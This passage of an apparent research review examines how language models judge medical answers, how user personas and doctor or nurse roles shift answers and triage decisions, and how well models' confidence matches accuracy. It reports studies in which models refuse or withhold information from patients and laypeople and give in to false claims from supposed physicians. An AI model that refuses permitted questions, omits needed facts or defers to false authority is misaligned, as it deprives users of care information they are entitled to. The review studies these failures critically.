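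A model judge can miss what a doctor would notice. In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026) had three models, the strongest being GPT-5 Mini from 2025, judge whether answers to patients left out anything important. The judges separated complete from incomplete answers with an AUROC of 0.49 to 0.66, close to guessing. When a judge and a clinician both called an answer incomplete, their reasons fully matched only 24.6% of the time. In one case about pregnancy, the clinician's reason was a missing warning about weights that could fall on the abdomen, while the judge's was a missing warning about conditions such as pre-eclampsia.

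Judge models differ in how much they favor long answers. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five models pairs of answers in which one was padded to nearly three times the length of the other. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 clearly preferred the longer answer, and GPT-4o was neutral. Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter answer, but it strongly preferred text with headings and bullet points to the same content in plain prose. If Claude Haiku 4.5, which Soumik did not test, has similar biases, formatting is a bigger concern than length for the study by Xiao and colleagues.

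A preference for long or heavily formatted answers could inflate the gain in depth, but it would not explain the fall in clarity. The fall in clarity is therefore more believable than the gain in depth, although the baseline's clarity score was already so close to 5 that it had little room to rise. Human readers also tend to trust longer answers more.

### When users say who they are

Users also describe themselves, for example as a nurse, a worried parent or a beginner with money, and this can change the answer. *Who's Asking?* (Kaur, Ayad and colleagues, 2025) rewrote 5,107 questions about recovery from opioid addiction as if a patient, a caregiver or a practitioner had asked them, and put them to five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both since replaced by stronger ones. Answers to the patient's version contained about 15% less information than answers to neutral wording,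 but offered more emotional support and used easier language. Answers to the practitioner's version contained the same amount of information as the neutral ones, in harder language. The models refused 15% of patients' questions and 5% of practitioners', although much of this came from the small Llama 3.1 8B, which refused 38% of patients' questions. The study did not check whether the information in the answers was correct.

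Models may leave out information for patients mainly when it conflicts with safety training. Gringras put the same cases to models as a patient and as a doctor, and listed the actions that a good answer should cover. Among the actions likely to conflict with safety training, such as giving the alprazolam schedule, five models covered 68.9% for patients and 82.0% for doctors. For the remaining actions, the figures were almost equal, at 71.2% and 72.9%.

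These figures come from only eight pairs of cases, and the two versions in each pair differed in wording and some clinical details as well as in who was asking. The gap in omissions also depends on which model judges the answers. The gap for Claude Opus 4.6's answers was 0.65 points on the four-point omission scale when Opus judged them itself, but 0.06 when Gemini 3 Flash did.

Users who call themselves experts can also get less complete answers. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Yousefi, Aiersilan and colleagues (2026) asked six models how to stop smoking, using twelve self-descriptions, and counted how many of seven basic facts each answer mentioned. Five of the six models gave self-described experts fewer facts than novices. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave novices 4.17 facts on average and experts 2.74. Its answer to a lung specialist who smoked in secret discussed shame among health workers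 and included two of the seven facts. The exception was GPT-5.5, which gave novices 4.72 facts and experts 4.92. All six models referred novices to a doctor or another authority more often than they referred experts. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the rates were 61% for novices and 9% for experts.

The two patterns are compatible. The doctors in Gringras's cases wanted restricted details for a patient, while the experts in the smoking study were asking about their own habit and might be expected to know the basics. A model may leave out risky details when answering a layperson and basic facts when answering a professional. This is a guess, because the experts and novices also differed in their smoking histories, and a program counted the facts by matching keywords.

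Yousefi and colleagues also tried a system prompt listing the facts every user should get as a remedy. On the three questions that did not concern pregnancy, the prompt raised Claude Sonnet's average from 3.71 facts to 5.08 and GPT-5.5's from 4.86 to 6.05. Grok 4.3's average fell from 6.14 to 5.53 as its answers became much shorter.

In finance, the best evidence concerns gender and financial literacy rather than profession. Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026), in *AI Financial Advice*, collected requests for advice from 952 American adults and gave them to GPT-5.2. The model recommended putting a smaller share of savings into stocks when the request came from a woman or from someone with low financial literacy. To find out why, the researchers added labels such as "I am a man" to requests that did not mention gender. The label alone accounted for about a third of the gap between men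 and women, and differences in what they had written accounted for the rest. A smaller share in stocks is not necessarily a mistake, but in the label test nothing else in the request had changed to justify it.

The asker's role may also affect whether an answer is correct. *Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026) reports that clinical models are less accurate when patients describe a case in their own words. A model may also defer to a doctor who is wrong. In *Why LLMs Give In*, Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026) asked five open-weight models medical questions and then challenged their correct answers with a false claim. The models gave in 5.05% of the time when the challenger claimed to be a layperson and 9.01% of the time when the challenger claimed to be a physician. After adjustment for differences between questions and models, the odds of giving in were 2.62 times as high for the physician.

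GPT-OSS-120B accepted false claims from physicians only 0.5% of the time, while DeepSeek-R1-Distill-70B did so 20.8% of the time. Ping and colleagues tested only false claims, so their results do not show whether a doctor who asks a neutral question gets a less accurate answer than a patient does.

Deferring to an expert helps a model when the expert is right. In *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making*, Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2026) gave models 308 exam-style cases, each with an answer supposedly chosen by a clinician. When that answer differed from its own, Claude Sonnet 5 switched to it 3.5% of the time when it was attributed to a medical student and 14.4% when it was attributed to a specialist. A specialist's correct answer raised the model's accuracy by 8.8 percentage points, while the same answer from a student lowered it by 4.2.

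Reasons influenced the models' answers more than professional titles did. A medical student who gave a valid reason corrected 58.0% of GPT-4o's wrong answers, compared with 36.4% for a specialist who gave none. However, plausible but made-up reasons for wrong answers led models to abandon about 30% of their correct decisions.

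## Doctor and nurse roles in triage decisions

An expert role that adds no medical knowledge can affect patients if it changes how readily a model sends them to hospital. *The Persona Paradox*, published in January 2026, tested this by changing one sentence in the system prompt. The sentence took the form "You are a [role]", with five roles: emergency physician, emergency nurse, bold emergency physician, cautious emergency physician and helpful assistant. A sixth version left the sentence out. The rest of the prompt stayed the same and asked for a single letter: A for staying at home, B for routine care or C for emergency care.

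The researchers used five open-weight medical models from 2024 and 2025. Four were HuatuoGPT-o1 reasoning models with 7, 8, 70 and 72 billion parameters. The fifth was Google's MedGemma 27B, which answers without writing out its reasoning. All five are much weaker than the current general models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

Most of the cases came from 1,466 emergency patients with a suspected stroke or transient ischaemic attack (a brief interruption of the brain's blood supply, often called a mini-stroke). The researchers added 201 routine cases to cover less urgent problems.

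### Gains on emergencies, losses on routine cases

On the emergency cases, the physician and nurse roles both raised accuracy by up to about 20 percentage points and lowered expected calibration error by a similar amount. On the routine cases, the same roles often made both measures worse. The results section gives the loss of accuracy as about 10 points, half of what the abstract implies. The paper charts these effects as changes from the baseline and has no table of the accuracies themselves.

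According to the paper, the two effects cancel out across all cases and leave a modest improvement. That is hard to reconcile with the headline figures, because there were seven times as many emergency cases as routine ones. A gain of 20 points on emergency cases and a loss of 10 on routine cases would raise overall accuracy by about 16 points. Either the typical gain was much smaller than 20 points, or the researchers gave the two groups equal weight.

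The improvement in calibration may only reflect the gain in accuracy. The researchers took each model's confidence from the probabilities it gave to the three letters. A model that gives its chosen letter a probability of 95% in every case and is right 60% of the time has a gap of 35 points between confidence and accuracy. If a role raises accuracy to 80% without changing the probabilities, the gap shrinks to 15 points, even though the model's confidence still doesn't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

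The models also did not always write the letter to which they gave the highest probability. With a medical role, the written letter matched the most probable one about 4 percentage points more often for HuatuoGPT-72B on emergency cases, but about 20 points less often for some smaller models on routine cases. The calibration figures for those smaller models therefore partly describe answers that a user would never have seen.

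### Why "cautious" did not reliably mean more cautious

The balance between over-triage and under-triage can vary widely between systems. *Comparison of Diagnostic and Triage Accuracy of Ada Health and WebMD* (Fraser, Crossland and colleagues, 2023) compared advice on 37 emergency department patients with physicians' judgement. Ada, a symptom-checking app, agreed with the physicians in 62% of cases and ChatGPT 3.5 in 59%. Ada's advice was too cautious in 24% of cases and unsafe in 14%, while ChatGPT's was unsafe in 41% and never too cautious. OpenAI has since replaced ChatGPT 3.5.

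*The Persona Paradox* used two further measures to track this balance. Risk propensity is the share of all cases that a model labels as emergencies, regardless of the care the patients need. Risk sensitivity is the number of over-triage errors divided by the number of under-triage errors. A ratio below 1 means that the model underestimates urgency more often than it overestimates it.

If the word "cautious" worked as intended, the cautious physician would have a higher risk propensity than the bold one in every model. HuatuoGPT-72B followed this pattern, with 0.72 for the cautious role and 0.69 for the bold one. MedGemma did the opposite, with 0.85 for cautious and 0.87 for bold, and HuatuoGPT-8B also labelled slightly more cases as emergencies in the bold role. In three of the five models, both roles had a higher risk propensity than the plain emergency physician, by at most 0.04. These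 differences are small, as 0.02 is about 33 of the 1,667 cases.

The error ratios were just as inconsistent. For HuatuoGPT-72B, the cautious role raised the ratio from 0.01 to 0.14, or from about one over-triage error for every 100 under-triage errors to one for every seven. For MedGemma, the bold role had the higher ratio, at 0.73 against 0.53 for the cautious role. A ratio can rise because the model misses fewer emergencies or because it sends more people to hospital needlessly, so an increase does not prove that patients are safer. The ratio also depends on the mix of cases, since a test with mostly emergencies offers few chances to over-triage.

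One possible reason for the inconsistency is that adjectives such as "bold" and "cautious" are vague. A bold emergency physician might send a patient home confidently or order a brain scan without hesitation. A cautious one might escalate every doubtful case or hesitate to treat a vague symptom as a stroke.

### A lower threshold for calling something an emergency

Medical roles raised risk propensity by up to 0.21 compared with the non-medical prompts, with the largest increase in HuatuoGPT-7B. This suggests a simpler explanation for the main result. The role may only make a model output "emergency" more often, which would raise accuracy where most patients have an emergency and lower it where most do not, without improving medical judgement.

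In a hypothetical example that groups self-care with routine care, a model without a role correctly labels 60% of emergencies and wrongly labels 20% of routine cases as emergencies. Adding the role raises both figures by 20 points, to 80% and 40%. The effect on 100 patients depends on how many of them are emergencies.

| Patients | Correct, no role | Correct, with role | Missed emergencies | Unnecessary emergency referrals |
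|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 emergencies, 10 routine | 62 | 78 | Fall from 36 to 18 | Rise from 2 to 4 |
| 10 emergencies, 90 routine | 78 | 62 | Fall from 4 to 2 | Rise from 18 to 36 |

Signal detection theory, a statistical account of yes-or-no decisions, separates the two things that could have changed. One is the ability to tell emergencies from other cases, written d′. The other is the criterion, the amount of evidence needed before the answer is "emergency". The first is

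$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

where H is the share of emergencies labelled correctly, F is the share of routine cases labelled as emergencies, and z converts a share into a position on a standard normal curve. In the example, d′ is 0.25 + 0.84 = 1.09 without the role and 0.84 + 0.25 = 1.09 with it. The model tells the two groups apart exactly as well as before, and only its criterion has moved.

In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked open-weight models whether an action was warranted, such as using a humidifier in a very dry room. They adjusted the models' internal values, then trained models to reproduce the adjusted behaviour. This moved the criterion, or how readily the models judged an action warranted, without significantly changing their ability to tell good actions from bad ones. Accuracy rose in models that had been too reluctant to act and fell in models that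 had been too ready. The study did not use roles, so it does not show that a doctor role works by moving the criterion.

Whether the explanation fits *The Persona Paradox* depends on how many cases had each reference label, which the paper does not report. Patients with a suspected stroke normally need emergency care, so most of the 1,466 probably had that label. The labels of the 201 routine cases are less certain. The paper cites Fraser and colleagues for these cases, and they mention a separate study of 201 primary care patients. According to *Evaluating diagnostic decision support systems*, a research grant summary on NIH RePORTER, their earlier studies took place in urgent primary care and the emergency department. Some of the 201 may therefore have needed emergency care too.

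If every stroke case had an emergency label and no routine case did, 88% of the patients would be emergencies. A program that always answered C (emergency) would be right 88% of the time overall and 100% on the emergency group. HuatuoGPT-72B, with a risk propensity of 0.72 in its cautious role, would miss at least 16 emergencies in every 100 cases. Under these assumptions, almost any change that made it answer "emergency" more often would improve its score.

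The size of the reported effects also fits. An increase of 0.21 in risk propensity, spread evenly over all patients, would raise accuracy on emergencies by 21 points. On routine cases, it would lower accuracy only where the earlier answer was right, so accuracy would fall by about 10 points if half of the earlier answers were right. This match is suggestive, but the largest changes in accuracy and in risk propensity may come from different models.

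The researchers could test this explanation with data they already have, because they recorded the probability each model gave to "emergency" in every case. They could calculate the AUROC with and without the role. If the role improves medical judgement, the AUROC should rise. If it only lowers the criterion for calling a case an emergency, the AUROC should stay about the same while the number of emergency labels increases.

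### Stating the trade-off directly

A developer can also tell a model how much worse it is to miss an emergency than to send someone to hospital needlessly. If a missed emergency is R times as costly, and the probability of an emergency is p, then sending the patient to hospital has the lower expected cost when

$$p > \frac{1}{1+R}$$

If a missed emergency is as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 50%. It falls to about 17% if a missed emergency is five times as bad, and to about 9% if it is ten times as bad.

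In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) put such ratios into the prompts of newer general models, including GPT-5.4, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Fable 5. They asked each model for the probability that a patient needed emergency care and, in a separate query, for a recommendation. They then compared the two answers to estimate the ratio implied by the model's decisions. When the prompt stated no ratio, the implied ratio varied widely between models and changed with the amount of reasoning. The developers of these models have since released stronger ones.

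With high reasoning, the models' probabilities separated emergencies from other cases very well, with AUROCs of 0.95 to 0.99 on 576 written cases. Most of the difference in their decisions therefore seems to come from where they set the threshold. However, the test had only 64 emergencies, and its cases were variations on a smaller number of cases written by physicians.

Most of the models responded to the stated ratio. GPT-5.4 followed it closely even with minimal reasoning. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 moved in the right direction but by less than requested, especially at extreme ratios. GPT-5-mini hardly moved with minimal reasoning. With reasoning on and a ratio of five or ten, GPT-5-mini caught a share of emergencies roughly 50% higher than in the published results for ChatGPT Health, a consumer service that reportedly ran on the same model, without making more unnecessary referrals.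 Lowering the referral threshold alone would normally increase unnecessary referrals, so the service's threshold was probably too high and its decisions inconsistent.

A numerical ratio seems to control models better than the word "cautious", but nobody has compared the two on the same models. The medical models in *The Persona Paradox* are older, and some of them might not have responded to a ratio either.

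### Safety questions and the clinicians' review

The researchers also gave the models 466 questions from patients, designed to draw out unsafe replies. The questions covered harmful advice, misdiagnosis and overconfidence, unlicensed medical practice, misinformation, and bias or stigma. In each prompt, the researchers added that the patient had no access to proper care and that a friend had said the idea was fine, and they asked for a brief reply.

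GPT-5 and the two largest HuatuoGPT models ranked the answers written under different roles. On average, they ranked answers from medical roles above those from non-medical roles for safety, helpfulness and factual accuracy. They also often ranked the cautious physician's answers as safer than the bold physician's. A cautious role may therefore have a more consistent effect on how an answer reads than on where the patient is sent.

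Although professional roles improved the average scores, some models did better without one on certain questions. The score was the mean reciprocal rank, which gives an answer 1 for first place, 0.5 for second, 0.33 for third and so on. On questions about unlicensed practice, HuatuoGPT-72B scored 0.55 for helpfulness with no role and 0.52 as an emergency physician. HuatuoGPT-70B was both safer and more helpful without the role on these questions. The researchers suggest that a professional role may encourage overconfidence. That is plausible where the danger is a chatbot acting like a licensed doctor, but HuatuoGPT-72B's gap of 0.03 is small.

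The judges rarely agreed on which answer was best in individual cases, with a Cohen's kappa between 0 and 0.1. Kappa is 0 when raters agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree.

Three clinicians then compared pairs of answers without knowing which role had produced them. Two had more than ten years of experience, one had recently graduated, and all three co-authored the paper. On safety, they preferred the medical role's answer in 77.5% of the judgements they made with at least 50% confidence, and in 83.0% of those they made with at least 70% confidence.

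These results are good evidence that the clinicians liked the medical answers, but poor evidence that model judges can replace clinicians. The researchers, who treat the results as support for the model judges on safety, selected 50 pairs on which all three judges had agreed, 25 in favour of a medical role and 25 in favour of a non-medical one. Clinicians who always agreed with the judges would therefore have preferred the medical role about half the time. If the confident judgements were spread evenly over the two sets, the clinicians chose the medical answer in at least 55% of the comparisons where every judge had rejected it.

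The clinicians agreed moderately with one another on safety, with an average kappa of 0.43. That corresponds to agreement on about 72% of answer pairs, if chance alone would produce agreement on half. The kappa is based on only 16 pairs, those on which the clinicians were reasonably confident.

Clinicians found the quality of the triage reasoning harder to judge. The paper reports low confidence in 95.9% of their responses, too many to calculate agreement. The 95.9% probably counts pairs on which at least one clinician was unsure, because the paper also reports a preference of 59.2% among confident judgements, and a handful of responses could not produce that figure. Either way, the clinicians' review does not establish that a medical role improves reasoning.

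### Choosing a system prompt for a hospital

An emergency role is worth testing in a service that sees only patients with suspected strokes, since it may reduce missed emergencies. The same prompt would be a poor default for a general advice line, where it could send many people with minor problems to hospital. The study did not include a family doctor role, so there is no evidence that matching the role to routine care would prevent the loss.

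A hospital could test each candidate prompt on its past cases, in the proportions it normally sees, and count missed emergencies and unnecessary referrals separately. The prompts should include one with no role and one that specifies how serious the two errors are relative to each other. The test set should include many emergencies, because with only 20, each missed one changes the miss rate by five percentage points.

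The hospital would have to repeat the test whenever it changed models. *Cross-Model Variability in Large Language Model Triage Behavior for Potential Stroke Symptoms* (2026) describes a person who wakes with a strange feeling in one arm and then does a partly reassuring self-check. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose to call 911 in every run, while Llama 3.3 70B always chose non-emergency help. A prompt that favours emergency care could change Llama's answer, but it couldn't make Claude choose 911 more often.

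Good results on suspected strokes may also not carry over to an ordinary emergency department. *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* (2026) compared urgency ratings from seven general models from 2025 with physicians' ratings for 39,375 patients at a Greek university hospital. The best two, DeepSeek V3.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, matched the physicians' rating 61.7% of the time. Stronger models have come out since, but a hospital would need similar evidence for its own model and prompt before letting the model decide who can wait.

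## Whether stated confidence matches accuracy

A model that makes mistakes can still be useful if it states lower confidence when it is likely to be wrong. A doctor could then rely more on an answer given with 95% confidence and look up one given with 60%. Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Confidence Fails* by asking five models to answer 500 four-option questions and give a confidence figure for each answer. The questions came from MedMCQA, a collection of Indian medical entrance exam questions. The newest model tested was GPT-5, which OpenAI has since replaced with stronger models.

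### A false warning and a missing answer

In the first test, the researchers added warnings to the questions but kept all the clinical details, so the questions were as answerable as before. The strongest warning said that the information might be insufficient for a definite diagnosis and told the model to answer cautiously if unsure. Accuracy and confidence hardly changed. With the strongest warning, GPT-4o's accuracy went from 78.4% to 80.4% and its average confidence from 90.9% to 89.5%. The paper treats the steady confidence as a failure to recognise uncertainty, but the warning was false, so the model did not make a mistake by ignoring it.

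In the second, more informative test, the researchers replaced the correct option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer", which then counted as the right choice.

| Model | Accuracy, original questions | Confidence, original questions | Chose "insufficient information" | Confidence after the change | Wrong with high confidence after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82.8% | 80.9% | 19.2% | 69.1% | 18.6% |
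| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 90.9% | 38.2% | 86.3% | 42.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 70.6% | 90.1% | 36.8% | 87.1% | 42.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.0% | 90.8% | 15.6% | 97.0% | 82.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 49.8% | 98.7% | 23.8% | 99.8% | 76.0% |

When the options no longer included the correct answer, GPT-5 chose a wrong one about four times in five, but its average confidence fell by 12 points. A user who disregarded every answer with a stated confidence below 80% would have avoided most of GPT-5's errors. Llama and Mistral became more confident when the correct answer was missing.

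Replacing the correct answer with "insufficient information" makes the models look worse than they were, because that option was not quite true. Each question still contained all its clinical details, so a model that knew the right drug could reasonably reject the option and pick the most similar drug on the list, though high confidence in that wrong drug is harder to excuse. "None of the above" would have been a fairer option.

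The researchers also compared each model's stated confidence with the probability it gave to the letter it chose. On the altered questions, GPT-4o's stated confidence averaged 86.3%, close to its average letter probability of 88.3%. Llama's stated confidence averaged 97.0%, but its letter probability averaged only 28.0%, barely above the 25% that would mean all four options were equally likely. OpenAI did not make these probabilities available for GPT-5.

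### Confidence that is too high and confidence that is uninformative

A model's confidence can be too high overall but still tend to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. It can also match accuracy on average without helping to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. In *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English*, Mariya (2026) found an example of each in two small open-weight models from 2024, Qwen2.5 7B and Jais 7B, which was adapted for Arabic. The test used 2,816 English and 4,927 Arabic multiple-choice questions. Confidence was measured as the probability of the chosen option, not as a figure the model stated in words.

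| Model and language | Accuracy | ECE before rescaling | ECE after rescaling | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, English | 56.1% | 0.388 | 0.068 | 0.734 |
| Qwen, Arabic | 43.0% | 0.487 | 0.035 | 0.646 |
| Jais, English | 36.9% | 0.244 | 0.042 | 0.600 |
| Jais, Arabic | 30.8% | 0.308 | 0.042 | 0.579 |

Qwen assigned more than 99% confidence to its answers on 68.9% of the English questions, but only 65.6% of those answers were correct. Its confidence greatly overstated its accuracy, but small differences in confidence still helped separate right answers from wrong ones. When Mariya kept only the 20% of English answers with the largest lead over the next option, the error rate fell from 43.9% to 9.8%.

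Jais's rescaled confidence did little to separate right answers from wrong ones. In one test split, 98% of its Arabic answers fell into two groups with average confidence of 27% and 33%, close to its overall accuracy of about 31%. That gives a low expected calibration error (ECE), but Jais's AUROC was about 0.6 or lower in both languages, where 0.5 is chance, whether Mariya ranked answers by the top probability or by its lead over the second. Even among the highest-ranked fifth of Arabic answers, 54.3% were wrong.

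The scores do not show that models are worse calibrated in Arabic, because the two sets of questions came from different exams and covered different subjects.

A larger model can have the same problem without any rescaling. Xiong and colleagues found that GPT-4, when told to reason step by step, gave 100% confidence to every answer on a set of school maths problems. It got 93.6% of them right, so its expected calibration error (ECE) was only 0.064, but the confidence figures could not be used to identify the wrong answers.

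### How temperature scaling works

The rescaling method in Mariya's study is temperature scaling, which divides a model's internal scores by a single number, the temperature T. It has five steps:

1. Put questions with known answers to the model and record its score for every option.
2. Divide all the scores by the same T.
3. Convert the results into probabilities that add up to 100%.
4. Try different values of T and keep the one that makes the known right answers most probable overall.
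5. Use that T, unchanged, on new questions.

If the score for option k is s_k, its probability after scaling is

$$p_k = \frac{e^{s_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/T}}$$

Suppose the four options in one question score 10, 2, 1 and 0, and those in another score 20, 2, 1 and 0. With T = 1, which leaves the scores as they are, the top option gets more than 99.9% in both questions. With T = 8.7, about the value that fitted Qwen's English answers, it gets 48% in the first and 75% in the second. The higher T makes the difference between the top scores visible, whereas at T = 1 both percentages are too close to 100% to show it.

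Temperature scaling shrinks the gap between the top two options' scores by the same factor in every question, so ranking the questions by that gap gives the same order and the same AUROC. The highest-scoring option also stays the highest, so accuracy does not change. Temperature scaling can therefore correct Qwen's excessive confidence, but it cannot make Jais's confidence informative.

The method also needs labelled questions similar to those the model will face. The best T for Qwen was 8.7 on the English questions and 10.9 on the Arabic ones. For Jais, it was 3.4 on the English questions and 5.7 on the Arabic ones. A hospital that fitted T to exam questions could not be sure that it suited questions from patients.

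### Medical images

Models that read scans are also overconfident. Byun, Corbeil and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*, tested eight open-weight models with 2 to 38 billion parameters on questions about radiology images. They asked each question 20 times and used the agreement among the answers as the measure of confidence. Accuracy ranged from 43% to 65% and average confidence from 64% to 95%. Every model was overconfident, by 19 to 34 percentage points.

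Larger models were not better calibrated. Between the 2-billion-parameter and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL, accuracy rose from 56.2% to 65.1%, but confidence also rose, from 86.0% to 95.4%, so the gap stayed at about 30 points. The gap was wider for open questions than for closed ones, such as yes-or-no questions, perhaps because a short list of answers limits what a model can invent.

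Agreement across repeated answers is a poor sign of accuracy when a model is repeating common patterns from its training data. If most chest X-rays in that data were normal, the model might call every X-ray normal 20 times out of 20 without using the image. Byun and colleagues cite this kind of reliance on language patterns as a known cause of invented findings. They also asked models to state their confidence as a figure, and these figures were usually less well calibrated than agreement. The study did not include the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

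### What a role does to confidence

A user who asks a model to answer as a cardiologist may get a more confident answer that is no more accurate. The triage study of doctor and nurse roles measured confidence from the probabilities of the answer letters, so it does not show how a role affects the confidence a model states. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testing this, although its experiment is easy to misread.

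Researchers gave Llama 3 70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o, all from 2024, sets of ten questions in physics, chemistry and biology, from high school to PhD level. In one prompt, they assigned the model a role, such as an expert, a layman or a randomly chosen person, and asked it to answer the questions. In a separate prompt, they described a person called "A" as an expert or a layman in the subject and asked the model how many of the ten questions A could answer correctly.

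The models were about equally accurate whichever role they played, but they estimated far higher accuracy for an expert than for a layman. The paper concludes that they overrate experts and underrate laypeople. That conclusion rests on comparing an estimate about another person with the score of a model playing that person. A real layman would do badly on PhD-level physics, so a low estimate for the layman is sensible. The models may only have failed to predict that playing a layman would not lower their own scores, which nobody had asked them to predict. The result does not establish that telling a model "You are an expert" raises its confidence in its own answers.

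Another experiment in the same paper asked models to assess themselves. The prompt assigned a race, gender and age group, then asked "how many questions you can answer correctly". The assigned role changed the confidence that Llama 3 and Claude 3 Sonnet stated, but hardly changed their accuracy. Both models underestimated their scores in every role, and more so as women than as men. GPT-4o's confidence was much the same in every role. This experiment did not include any expert roles.

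In the simplest comparison, from 2023, Xiong and colleagues began otherwise identical prompts for GPT-3.5 with either "You are a confident GPT" or "You are a cautious GPT". Expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.274 for the confident role and 0.281 for the cautious one, and the area under the ROC curve (AUROC) was 0.57 and 0.59. These differences are too small to matter. But GPT-3.5 is long out of date, and an adjective may have less effect than a profession, so the result doesn't establish how "You are an experienced cardiologist" affects a current model's stated confidence.

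### Money questions and forecasts

Stated confidence is harder to check against accuracy in financial advice, because the right answer depends on the person. PBS News' *When managing your money* (2026), an article by the finance professor Pawan Jain, warns readers against trusting a chatbot's confident tone. It cites a 2025 survey of 2,000 American adults in which 19% reported losing more than $100 by following a chatbot's financial advice. The survey came from Pearl.com, a professional services platform with a commercial interest in the subject. It relied on self-reported losses and did not compare chatbots' confidence with their accuracy.

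*AI is giving people bad money advice*, Live Science's reprint of the article, describes a recently retired woman of 63 who asks a chatbot when to start taking Social Security, the American state pension. The chatbot's confident answer is to claim now, but it may not account for her spouse being younger and in poor health, which can reverse the right decision. Confidence of 90% could be justified for the question she typed but far too high for her actual situation. A good calibration test would remove a fact like the spouse's health and check whether the stated confidence fell or the response included a question about the missing fact. The medical experiment with added warnings left all the facts in place, so it did not test this.

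*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) tested five models on 300 questions from Kalshi, an American exchange where people trade on future events. All the questions were settled after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have memorised the results. Each model predicted yes or no and stated the probability that the answer was yes. Expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, ranged from 0.120 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.395 for GPT-5.2. Stronger models have since overtaken all five.

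The figure for GPT-5.2 is probably much too high. A model that predicts "no" should give a probability of yes below 50%, but GPT-5.2 did so on only one of 300 questions. It seems to have stated its confidence in whichever answer it gave, rather than the probability of yes. The paper's other figures support this. Only about a third of the events to which GPT-5.2 gave 90% or more happened, yet only 27.7% of its answers above 90% were wrong, which is possible only if many of those answers were "no".

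Comparing average confidence with accuracy avoids most of this problem. GPT-5.2 averaged 80.1% confidence and 65.3% accuracy, so it was overconfident by about 15 points. Claude Opus 4.5 was overconfident by 4.5 points and Qwen3-235B by 16. All five models were overconfident, but Nel's conclusion that extended reasoning harms calibration relies heavily on GPT-5.2's doubtful ECE.

These results apply to forecasting. Only eight of the 300 questions were in the financial category, while nearly half were about sport or politics. Predicting an election is a different task from explaining a pension rule or deciding whether to repay a mortgage.

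### Why hard questions produce the most overconfidence

People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern psychologists call the hard-easy effect. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found it in language models too. They tested eleven models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, on six sets of questions. Average confidence was 88% and average accuracy was 79%. The models were overconfident on logic problems from the American law school entrance test, where they got 58.6% right. On science trivia and reading comprehension, all except the small Llama 3.1 8B were underconfident.

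A model can be underconfident on easy questions and overconfident on hard ones without a general tendency to overstate its confidence. Suppose it gets 95% of easy questions right and 45% of hard ones. If its confidence only partly reflects difficulty, it might state 85% confidence on the easy questions and 60% on the hard ones. It would then be underconfident by 10 points on the easy questions and overconfident by 15 on the hard ones. The size of these gaps depends on how well the model distinguishes hard questions from easy ones.

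Michael and colleagues created the LifeEval test to vary difficulty without changing the type of question. The model receives a person's sex and current age, guesses their age at death, and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US government life tables give the real probability. For the one-year range, the models stated 34.2% on average, but the real figure was 9.6%.

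Reasoning models were much better calibrated on LifeEval. Their average ECE was 0.037, compared with 0.150 for the other models, although their guesses scored only slightly higher on average (54.2% versus 52.8%). Their overconfidence also rose much less as the task got harder. The extra reasoning may have helped them estimate the probabilities, which anyone can calculate from a life table. No such table exists for a patient's unusual mix of symptoms, so the advantage may be smaller in medicine.

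Overconfidence tends to increase as questions get harder (the hard-easy effect), so a single calibration figure may not apply to questions of different difficulty. GPT-5's confidence was close to its accuracy on MedMCQA, where it got 83% of the original questions right, but it could still be overconfident on rare diseases or complicated cases, where a warning would be most useful.

### Confidence before and after answering

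Models also seem to become more confident once they have written an answer. Xu, Wen and colleagues tested GPT-4o on 100 questions from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that are hard for language models. They asked for confidence in three ways:

| Request | Average confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Answer a question and state confidence in the answer | 87% | 31% |
| Answer ten questions, then estimate how many are right | 78% | 36% |
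| Estimate how many of ten questions it could answer, without answering them | 25% | 36% |

The last two rows both use groups of ten, so grouping cannot explain the drop from 78% to 25%. Answering the questions seems to have caused the drop. Once an answer is in the text, a model may tend to continue in a way that supports it, but the experiment did not test this explanation. It also did not show the models the same answers under somebody else's name, so it cannot separate a preference for their own answers from the effect of seeing any answer.

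### What reduces overconfidence, and what it costs

Asking for confidence without an answer, then asking for the answer separately, is cheap and needs no access to the model's internal scores. Across nine sets of science questions, it lowered average ECE from 0.270 to 0.145 for Llama 3, from 0.332 to 0.138 for Claude 3 Sonnet and from 0.232 to 0.132 for GPT-4o, compared with asking for both together. (The paper's table appears to swap the averages for Claude and GPT-4o, and these figures are recalculated from its detailed results.)

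Most of the improvement came on hard questions. On college biology, where the models were already right about 90% of the time, expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.014 to 0.171 for Llama 3 and from 0.042 to 0.171 for Claude, because they became underconfident. The method also gives one estimate for a whole group of questions, so a user might learn that about six of ten answers are right but not which six.

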